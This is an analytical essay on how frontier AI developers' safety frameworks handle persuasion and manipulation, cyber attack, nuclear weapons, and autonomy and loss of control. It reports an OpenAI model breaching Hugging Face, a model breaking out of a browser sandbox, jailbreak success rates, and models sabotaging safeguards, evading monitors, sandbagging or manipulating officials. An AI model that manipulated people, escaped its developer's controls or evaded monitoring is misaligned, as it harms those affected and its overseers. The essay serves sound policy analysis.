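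Separate documents at least make this difference visible. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its only framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, and attributed the addition to its own research. The change also brought the framework into line with the Code's list, though the research may well be the full explanation. Because the framework serves both purposes, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would keep manipulation in it if the law no longer required it.

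## Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months later. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, including honest argument. Manipulation is the harmful part of persuasion, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases.

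### How each developer treats the risk

In OpenAI's 2023 beta framework, a model was Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Mowshowitz summarised the High level as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI rated its recent models Medium, the highest rating a model could have and still be released under the beta framework.

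OpenAI dropped persuasion in version 2 and did not make it a Research Category, so its promise to develop threat models and better measurements for those categories does not cover persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing this risk before releasing models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told them it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems came closer to posing them. The Medium ratings for persuasion make her concern reasonable, but they do not show that OpenAI dropped the category to avoid a High rating.

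When Google DeepMind added its manipulation level, a representative said the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation. The company leaves deceptive uses of its models mainly to its Usage Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for misaligned AI might cover a model that manipulated people to sabotage safety research, but it would not cover a person's use of the model to manipulate voters. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft have no threshold for manipulation either.

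### The reasons OpenAI gives

OpenAI explains the removal with two arguments in one paragraph of version 2. It concludes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but does not say which criterion they fail.

One argument is that the framework covers only harms that meet OpenAI's definition of severe, and that persuasion does not cause such harms. OpenAI states the first premise and leaves the second implicit. A stolen election would not meet the definition by itself. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. These harms, too, would count only if they led to casualties or economic damage on the required scale.

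OpenAI's other argument is that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cites its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. This argument justifies removing persuasion only if a developer should not set thresholds for a risk when much of the remedy lies with others.

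The need for a response from society gives OpenAI good reason to work with others, but it only weakly justifies having no threshold of its own for persuasion. OpenAI does not use that justification for other risks. At the Critical level for biology, it promises both to halt development and to contribute to pandemic preparedness. For cybersecurity, it combines its own safeguards with work on better policies and tools for defence.

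Labels showing where content came from can help someone who sees a fake video, but are less useful to someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot and finds its arguments convincing.

### Mowshowitz's argument about reversibility

The only technical explanation Mowshowitz found in OpenAI's criteria for removing persuasion was the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. On his reading, persuasion fails this test because it works gradually and society can correct its effects. OpenAI has not confirmed his inference.

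He accepts leaving out repairable harms, but objects that people must want to repair a harm, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them not to. The harm would then be irremediable in practice. He adds that a model at the old Critical level could presumably convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not at that level.

Mowshowitz is right that the harm passes the test if the model convinces everyone who could notice the harm and respond. If it convinces only some of them, the others can still object, investigate and reverse the decision. He thinks the problem begins well below the Critical level, but does not say how far below.

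### An election campaign and a single official

Whether a safety framework covers persuasion and manipulation depends heavily on the threat model. In one hypothetical case, a campaign uses AI models to hold private conversations with millions of voters before an election. In another, a model manipulates one person with authority over a dangerous system, such as an official who controls access to deadly pathogens.

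| OpenAI's test | Election campaign | Manipulation of one official |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes |
| Measurable | Researchers can measure changes in attitudes, but not easily the effect on an election | Doubtful, because tests on volunteers may not predict how a trained official would respond |
| Severe | Passes only if later acts of the winner count | Passes if the official's decision could kill thousands |
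| Net new | Probably passes because of scale and cost | Depends on whether AI can do what human manipulators could not, or do it much more cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Doubtful | Passes if the official's act causes immediate or irreversible harm |

OpenAI's severity argument is most convincing for the election. The wrong winner might start a war or ruin an economy, but many other decisions would come between the AI conversations and the disaster. If such a long causal chain were enough, almost anything that affects politics could qualify. Yet OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement without describing the disaster it would lead to, so it does not always require a short and complete causal chain.

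Society can also respond to a campaign to sway an election, since journalists can expose it, online platforms can remove accounts, and courts can examine violations of election law. Mowshowitz's objection is weaker here because the losing side, and many people the models never reached, would still want to reverse the result.

Whether the harm is reversible depends on the outcome. A voter may abandon a belief within months, but the winner of an election stays in office for years. The next election can usually correct the mistake, unless the winner has made fair elections impossible.

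OpenAI's arguments are much weaker in the official's case. One decision could lead directly to thousands of deaths, and neither content labels nor election law would prevent it. It wouldn't matter if the official regretted the decision the next day. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger here because the manipulated person may also be the one responsible for raising the alarm. Requiring two people to approve dangerous actions would help, since the model would then have to persuade both or deceive one into thinking the other had checked.

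The case might still not justify tracking persuasion. Spies and confidence tricksters manipulated officials long before 2021, so a model that manipulated one person at a similar cost would not create a new risk. The risk would be new if a model could cheaply and persistently pursue thousands of officials at once until one gave in.

OpenAI partly covers this case in its Research Category for Long-range Autonomy, which includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed" by a model carrying out a severe threat without human direction. But this would not cover a person who directed the model's conversations with an official, and a Research Category has no binding threshold.

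Persuasion as a whole therefore does not clearly fail any one test. OpenAI's reasons for removing it fit mass influence campaigns reasonably well. But OpenAI needs only one risk that meets all five tests to track a capability, and manipulation of powerful individuals might be one. The strongest reason to exclude that case is that nobody has a good way to measure it, but OpenAI did not mention this in its explanation.

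### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind sets an exploratory Critical Capability Level for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

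By this definition, even a very persuasive model reaches the level only if it changes what people do as well as what they believe in a high-stakes context, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The framework does not list these contexts, so readers cannot tell whether they include conversations with officials who control dangerous systems.

The level also covers only misuse. It could apply if a person used a model to manipulate an official, but a misaligned model doing so for its own ends would fall under Google DeepMind's domain for AI research and misalignment. The relevant Tracked Capability Level in that domain depends on the model's stealth and awareness of its situation, which are different abilities from persuasion.

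### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100, or divided a hypothetical sum between two investment funds. The researchers then assigned them to one of three groups:

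- **Explicit steering:** participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering:** participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** participants read a set of cards that favoured one side.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and could act on them. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a campaign group. Participants learned at the end that the petition and the group were fictitious.

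The results differed by subject. Both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing people's views on policy and getting them to sign a petition, but the researchers found no significant effect on donations. In finance, both versions changed beliefs and made people more willing to stake part of their bonus on their chosen strategy. In health, the version told to manipulate people made them more likely to switch their preference to the other supplement, but neither version significantly changed what they did. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

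The researchers also counted uses of eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear and false claims of urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. The two kinds of steering were about equally effective at changing views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These associations are tentative because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

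The counts are also uncertain because another AI model identified the techniques. That model was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples, but 57 per cent accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

These experiments can show whether Gemini changes beliefs and behaviour in a few settings, which is part of what Google DeepMind's level requires. They cannot show whether severe harm would follow, because the researchers could not ethically cause it and because studying individuals who talk to a model provides little evidence about how whole societies might be manipulated. The researchers also did not test whether AI could write propaganda for other people to distribute. Results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so a company that tests manipulation in one country may learn little about its model's effect in another.

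The choice of comparison also matters. Reading cards is a reasonable stand-in for looking up information without AI, but before generative AI, someone who wanted to manipulate voters could have hired skilled people to talk to them.

### Can AI out-persuade experts?

The strongest recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at UK AISI and universities including Oxford, released in June 2026 and later extended. Its four experiments compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

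In three of the experiments, participants gave their opinion on a UK policy before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's additional shift |
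|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

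The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants largely could not tell true claims from false ones.

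A fourth experiment tested behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p compared with the control conversation. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased it by about 7p.

Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect of the earlier fundraising conversations on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

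### Persuasive power and severe harm

These results are evidence of persuasive power, but they do not establish that AI persuasion can cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, because the experiments measured policy opinions and donations of up to £1. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's effect may differ when the stakes are higher. They also tested conversations between strangers, so their results do not show how an AI would compare with a colleague whom an official already trusts.

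The experiments are relevant to three of OpenAI's other tests. They show that researchers can measure persuasive ability, which weakens any general claim that persuasion can't be measured. An anonymous AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the risk was difficult to evaluate before release. Both points can be true, because a company may measure a model's persuasiveness accurately without knowing how much harm it would cause.

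The results also support the case that AI persuasion is net new, because scale and cost count in OpenAI's test. A candidate trailing by 500,000 votes would need about 250,000 people to switch sides to win. If one conversation in 50 changed a vote, the campaign would need about 12.5 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take human canvassers about 2.9 million hours. AI models could hold many of them at once.

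The campaign would still need millions of people willing to talk for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message tends to matter more than how persuasive it is. Existing attitudes and limited attention also constrain lasting changes in public opinion. A small improvement in persuasive skill may therefore matter less to an election than control of a popular platform.

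The follow-up gives some support to the view that persuasion fails OpenAI's last test, on reversibility, since beliefs mostly returned towards where they would otherwise have been. This evidence is not conclusive, because a campaign could talk to voters shortly before they vote, and an official needs to stay persuaded only until the decision is made. The study also did not establish whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

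The results offer limited support for Mowshowitz's argument. They show that AI can beat expert persuaders, but an average shift of about 13 points is far from convincing everyone who might reverse a harm. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Slightly more than half of the opponents remained unconvinced after talking to an AI and could still object.

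For the official, even a low success rate could be dangerous. A model that persuades one person in a thousand to break a safety rule would fail almost every time, but one success might be enough. The average shift in political opinion is a poor guide to how often this would happen. A more relevant experiment would test whether a model can persuade trained staff to violate procedures in a realistic simulation, and whether a second reviewer notices.

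### Monitoring after release

OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI argues that many of these risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than evaluations before it. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the document's three other risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation.

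There is a good case for monitoring influence campaigns, because their danger depends on who runs them, how many people they reach and whether many accounts act together. A company cannot learn any of this by testing a model in advance, but if it hosts the model itself, it can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts while a campaign is under way.

Monitoring reveals less about how persuasive a model is, because OpenAI can see the messages but usually not whether they changed anyone's mind. Looking for manipulative language may not help much either. In the AISI and Oxford experiments, AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which resembles what a chatbot does when someone asks for help with an essay. In Google DeepMind's policy studies, the model that used manipulative techniques more often was no more effective.

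By preferring monitoring, OpenAI concedes that it may release a much more persuasive model before it knows how people will use it. That is acceptable if the harm develops slowly enough for the company to notice and stop it, which is much the same assumption that the fifth test relies on. OpenAI also concedes that the developer has an important role in responding, which weakens the earlier argument that persuasion mainly needs solutions from society.

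The assumption that monitoring can catch manipulation in time is least safe for one-to-one manipulation. A single conversation with an official would not look like a coordinated campaign, so OpenAI might discover it only after the official had acted. OpenAI says that "many" manipulation risks suit monitoring, which leaves room for exceptions, but it proposes no test before release for those. Even an imperfect test of whether a model can talk people into breaking safety rules could give the company a reason to add safeguards before someone used the model that way.

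## Cyber attack and nuclear weapons

OpenAI has binding thresholds for cyber attack but only studies nuclear risk. Google DeepMind covers both, and Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for either. If developers chose risk domains by the size of the possible harm alone, nuclear weapons would be easier to justify including than cyber attack. However, cyber attacks happen every day, and a company can test directly how well a model carries them out. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and much of the knowledge needed to test how much a model could help with one is secret.

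### What OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. The model could do this by automating either a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI is concerned at this level about the volume of attacks. Attackers already do these things, but they need skilled people, which limits how many targets they can reach. Removing that limit could upset the balance between attack and defence.

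The Critical threshold concerns attacks that are harder to prepare for. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that one actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

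OpenAI's own infrastructure is on that list because a model could use the same skills to escape its developer's controls. That danger is indirect, like Undermining Safeguards, but cyber attack qualifies for tracking because it can also cause severe harm directly.

### Whether cyber harm is net new and irremediable

Criminals and governments were attacking computers long before 2021, but cyber attack still passes OpenAI's "net new" test because OpenAI counts scale, actor and cost as parts of the outcome. For example, a large intelligence agency could already find unknown flaws in hardened systems, but one person working alone usually could not.

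OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors", which means that attackers could already cause the same kinds of harm on a smaller scale. This doesn't disqualify High capabilities from counting as new, but their novelty is entirely a matter of degree, so the case for it depends heavily on the phrase "at that scale" in the test.

Software makers can usually patch a flaw once they learn of it, but a patch only prevents further attacks that use the flaw. It does not remedy harm already done, such as the theft of data, the destruction of a generator, or the death of a patient while a hospital's systems were down. Operators of power stations and factories may also be slow to install patches because they cannot easily shut their equipment down.

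Whether the harm can be repaired doesn't matter for a sudden attack, such as one that cuts off a country's electricity, because immediate harm is enough to meet OpenAI's last criterion.

The larger volume of ordinary attacks that OpenAI expects at High is a harder case. Automation could lead to additional ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. If each attack cost $5 million, it would take 40,000 additional attacks to cause $200 billion of damage. They would probably be spread over months or years, giving software makers, insurers and the police time to respond. This resembles the large-scale fraud considered earlier, which probably fails the test.

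OpenAI can still track cybersecurity because a capability area needs only one risk that meets all five tests, and a sudden attack on critical systems meets them. The High threshold then also covers slower harms that might not have qualified by themselves. Fraud is not grouped with any risk that qualifies. If OpenAI had defined a broader capability area called "automated crime", the attack on the power grid would have qualified the whole area, including fraud. Where a company draws the boundaries of a domain can therefore matter as much as the tests it applies.

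### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. Tracking cybersecurity led to the main steps taken in August and September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
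| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with access to its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

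The Critical designation rested on two kinds of evidence. Astra first scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra managed to run its own code on the target much more often than the earlier model Sol, and used far less text to do so. Astra also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

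Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it found several flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, because OpenAI's announcement describes only a few targets in detail. OpenAI assumed that success against a browser and an operating system would carry over to other critical systems. This is the cautious assumption, since both are among the most heavily defended software in ordinary use.

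OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the early evidence about Astra and to the breach of Hugging Face by another OpenAI model, so most of the two-week pause might have happened even if cybersecurity had never been a Tracked Category. The stricter controls, however, followed directly from the assessment of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced them one day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical. They included isolated test environments, more encryption for the model's weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

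OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it was checking. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

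OpenAI had to guard against two dangers, malicious users and a model that takes harmful actions without a user's instruction. To address the first, it trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on automatic filters and account monitoring.

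For the second danger, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it, and that OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. This broader response suits a Critical model, because keeping the model away from criminals would not stop it from attacking someone by itself.

### What happened to the rule to halt development

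The only response that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lists for a model with Critical cyber ability is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contained no such standard when it appeared. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

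OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 18 August, it said that some training and evaluation already met its new controls, while a "significant number" of other workloads remained paused. It prioritised safety and alignment work when moving workloads into the new environments. OpenAI did not mention the rule to halt development in its August announcements or in the one on 1 September, so outsiders have to judge for themselves whether it followed the rule.

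The answer depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only after OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, the company had no reason to halt, because it had already put new safeguards in place by then. But OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and by that practice the rule applied to Astra from 7 August.

It also depends on what OpenAI had to do before it could continue. The rule requires the company to specify safeguards, and OpenAI described stricter controls on the same day it announced its doubts, so on a literal reading the halt could have ended almost immediately. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. This requirement is more demanding, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

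OpenAI decided workload by workload what could continue. A reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected "halt further development" to mean a complete stop, followed by the publication of a new standard that outsiders could compare with the company's safeguards. OpenAI's approach may have been the better policy, because a complete stop would also have delayed the safety research on Astra, but OpenAI did not explain why it differed from what the framework's words suggest.

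*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a newer process that depends less on a single threshold. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live access to the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also said it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until that model met its safety standards. OpenAI can pause at any stage if its safeguards are inadequate, whatever the risk domain.

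Despite these qualifications, the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to disclose a dangerous capability before release, and its public wording let others compare the evidence with the claim. The thresholds worked better for drawing attention to a danger than for determining what the company would do next.

### Anthropic's reasons for having no cyber threshold

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic gave its reasons for not setting a cyber threshold. It listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability that needed significant investigation and might need stronger safeguards. The term covered the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

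One reason was that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Anthropic promised to keep assessing the risk, aiming to set both in a future version. It gave a similar reason for leaving out highly persuasive models, which it did not think it understood well enough to make commitments about.

Anthropic's other reason, which is more specific to cyber attack, was that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary by the time models had these abilities, because people could use similar abilities for defence. A model that finds flaws in software for an attacker can also find them for the company that wrote it, so that the company can fix them.

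In the same version, Anthropic gave the opposite reason for covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It required stronger protections there because a capable model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Together, the two passages imply that a danger needs a threshold if AI helps attackers and there is no good reason to expect it to help defenders as much, though Anthropic never presented this as a selection criterion.

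This criterion explains Anthropic's treatment of cyber attack in 2025 fairly well. It also has an advantage over OpenAI's last test, because it depends on the balance between attack and defence before any harm occurs, while OpenAI's depends on whether people could repair the harm afterwards. Its weakness is that a balance that favours defence in the long run does not protect anyone in the meantime. If an attacker gets a model first, or a hospital takes months to install a patch, the same capability helps the attacker more.

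OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept that AI will help defenders too, but they take this into account at a later stage. OpenAI uses it to decide who gets access, so that defenders can use Astra's strongest abilities before most other people. Google DeepMind uses it to decide how much security a model needs. Even if they misjudge how strong defence is, both still have a reason to test for the danger. Anthropic used the same point to postpone the threshold itself, so a mistake about defence would matter more.

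In the meantime, Anthropic committed to consulting experts, testing models before or after release, and recording important results alongside its formal capability reports. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. Because the tests could come after release, the policy would have let Anthropic release a model before knowing how good the model was at cyber attack.

Version 3.0 was the first major revision after this promise, but Anthropic dropped the entry on cyber operations instead of adding a threshold. In the version 3.4 changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasoning. It does not mention cyber attack in the changelog entries for later versions. Williams and Freund's suggestion that Anthropic no longer thought the risk catastrophic enough remains plausible.

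One of the two reasons given in 2025, that nobody knows where to set a threshold, is harder to argue now that OpenAI has written one, tested a model against it and acted on the result. Astra found and exploited chains of unknown flaws, so it can do at least the first of the three things that Anthropic described. The other reason, about defence, remains unsettled because nobody yet knows whether models like Astra will help defenders more than attackers.

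Even without a threshold, Anthropic can restrict a model because of its cyber abilities. In version 2.2, the company said it would consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing such models in phases. OpenAI later did roughly the same with Astra. Anthropic can also pause, and its separate compliance framework covers cyber attack. But its main policy does not specify what level of cyber ability would lead to any of these steps, so outsiders could not show that Anthropic had broken a promise if it took none of them.

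### OpenAI's reasons for only studying nuclear weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to its Research Categories in April 2025. It gave reasons why an attack is unlikely and why the company cannot measure the danger.

| OpenAI's reason | Why it makes an attack less likely | Why it makes the danger hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A working weapon requires a great deal of information and expertise | Few people have them | Good tests would need the same experts |
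| Much of that information is classified | Attackers cannot easily get it | OpenAI cannot freely use it to write or mark a test |
| Builders need fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), special equipment and knowledge of ballistics | A model cannot supply the material or equipment | No direct effect |
| The law controls both the information and the equipment | Attackers risk discovery when they try to obtain them | OpenAI cannot fully study weapons development outside a classified setting |

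The physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon are the best reason to think that a terrorist group would gain little from a model. Even with a perfect bomb design, a novice would still need plutonium, whereas a novice who wants to grow a pathogen may mainly lack skill, which a model can partly provide.

But the argument about physical barriers does not exclude nuclear weapons under OpenAI's own tests. The "plausible" test has no minimum probability, so nuclear weapons would fail it only if the barriers closed every pathway that AI enables. The barriers may come close to doing so for a small group, but they do much less to stop a government that already has nuclear material and equipment and wants to finish a weapon sooner.

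OpenAI's definition of the nuclear category includes state programmes, covering a model that could "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" while the effort remains undetected. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programmes gave the design of new weapons and the acceleration of existing work as examples. Nuclear risk looks smaller when a threat model includes only terrorists than when it also includes governments.

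Classification better explains OpenAI's decision. If a model proposes a solution to a difficult problem in weapons design, a tester without access to classified information may be unable to tell whether it would work, and one with access may be forbidden to tell OpenAI or the public. The test questions could also be classified, because they might reveal which problems matter.

This is an obstacle for OpenAI, but a government laboratory could write the test, run it on a model and report only whether the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion allows for this, since it requires that the company be able to "construct or adopt" an evaluation. Whether nuclear risk meets the criterion therefore depends on what a government is willing to do for a developer. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different answers because only one has a government partner.

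Nuclear weapons easily pass the other tests about the harm itself, because a nuclear explosion in a city could kill far more than thousands of people and nobody could undo it. The "net new" test is less certain. Governments built these weapons without AI, but it might be enough if AI greatly reduced the time or cost. Measurability is the only test where OpenAI has a strong case that nuclear weapons fail, and the company does not always insist on that test, as the earlier discussion of AI self-improvement showed.

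OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons and tests those refusals. It also says it will work with US national security officials on better ways to assess the danger. These steps are sensible, but refusal tests measure whether a model will help, not how much it could help if someone got around the refusals.

The reasons apply less well to radiological weapons. Such weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so building one does not require fissile material or secret knowledge of bomb design. OpenAI calls radiological and nuclear risks "related but distinct" and prioritizes nuclear weapons because they would probably do much more damage. Most radiological attacks might not cause thousands of deaths, although contaminating a large city could be extremely expensive. OpenAI could have rejected radiological weapons on grounds of severity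 and nuclear weapons on grounds of measurability, but it put them in one category with one explanation.

Legal requirements have had little effect on this. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names nuclear and radiological weapons but gives them no tier of their own. In it, OpenAI repeats the reasons from the Preparedness Framework and says it "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats.

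### Nuclear weapons at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its single CBRN domain and gives no separate reason for either. The domain's Critical Capability Level concerns a model's ability to help people with low to medium resources.

This coverage may mean little for nuclear weapons in practice. The lack of fissile material is most likely to stop people with low to medium resources. A model would probably reach the level by helping with biological or chemical weapons long before it made a nuclear attack by such people much more likely. The level does not obviously apply to a state programme with greater resources, which a model's advice might help more. Google DeepMind's list is broader than OpenAI's, but readers cannot tell whether the company tests for nuclear risk in a way that could by itself show that a model has reached the level.

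A combined domain still has some advantages. Google DeepMind does not have to prove that it can measure nuclear risk before including it, and a new nuclear scenario would fit under the existing level without changing the framework. OpenAI would first have to make the category a tracked one and write thresholds for it.

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, both CBRN thresholds, one for people with basic technical training and one for state programmes, included nuclear weapons. Since version 3.0, the policy has referred only to chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

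The new emphasis on catastrophe could explain why Anthropic removed radiological weapons from its policy, since many of them would cause local harm, but not why it removed nuclear weapons. Anthropic's 2025 criterion cannot explain this either, because nobody has suggested that AI will soon provide a good defence against a nuclear explosion. Cyber attack and nuclear weapons were removed together, although Anthropic's earlier reasoning would have led it to treat them in opposite ways.

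Another possible explanation for keeping biological weapons and dropping nuclear ones is that Anthropic may consider whether AI could remove the main obstacle to an attack today. It covers novel chemical and biological weapons because a model could replace scarce experts. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is arguably obtaining material, which a model cannot replace. The policy does not make this argument, which again applies better to terrorists than to governments.

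The removal therefore matters most for state programmes. In 2025, a model that substantially sped up a government's work on a nuclear weapon would have crossed Anthropic's higher threshold, and the company expected to require much stronger protections for such a model. In version 3.4, the closest threshold is the one for automated research, which includes weapons development. A model reaches it only if it can do or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, so a model could give a weapons programme considerable help without reaching it. Because Anthropic currently focuses its evaluations on AI research, its tests might also miss such help.

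## Autonomy and loss of control

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each began with a category or threshold for autonomous models, and each has since split or replaced it. Their current categories reflect four concerns: that a model might act for long periods without direction, copy itself and acquire money and computing power, weaken the safeguards placed on it, or pursue goals its developers did not intend (misalignment).

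A model can raise one of these concerns without the others. For example, a coding agent may work alone for a week without interfering with its monitors. A much weaker model may try to deceive its overseers without ever succeeding.

### Capabilities and propensities

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do.

| Concern | Capability or propensity | What a test has to establish |
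|---|---|---|
| Acting for long periods without direction | Capability | Whether the model can finish a long task without human help |
| Replicating and acquiring resources | Capability, though doing it uninstructed also takes a propensity | Whether the model can set up and pay for a running copy of itself |
| Weakening safeguards | Both | Whether the model can get past its monitors, and whether it tries |
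| Pursuing unintended goals | Propensity | What the model does when it could gain by ignoring its developers' intentions |

OpenAI makes the same distinction in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It defines Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation as abilities, but Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards as "ability and propensity".

Tests designed to measure what a model can do are poorly suited to measuring what it tends to do. A model needs to succeed only once to show that it can do something, but it could behave well in every test and still misbehave later. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of every 100,000. A company that ran 10,000 tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet over ten million real tasks the model would do something catastrophic about 100 times.

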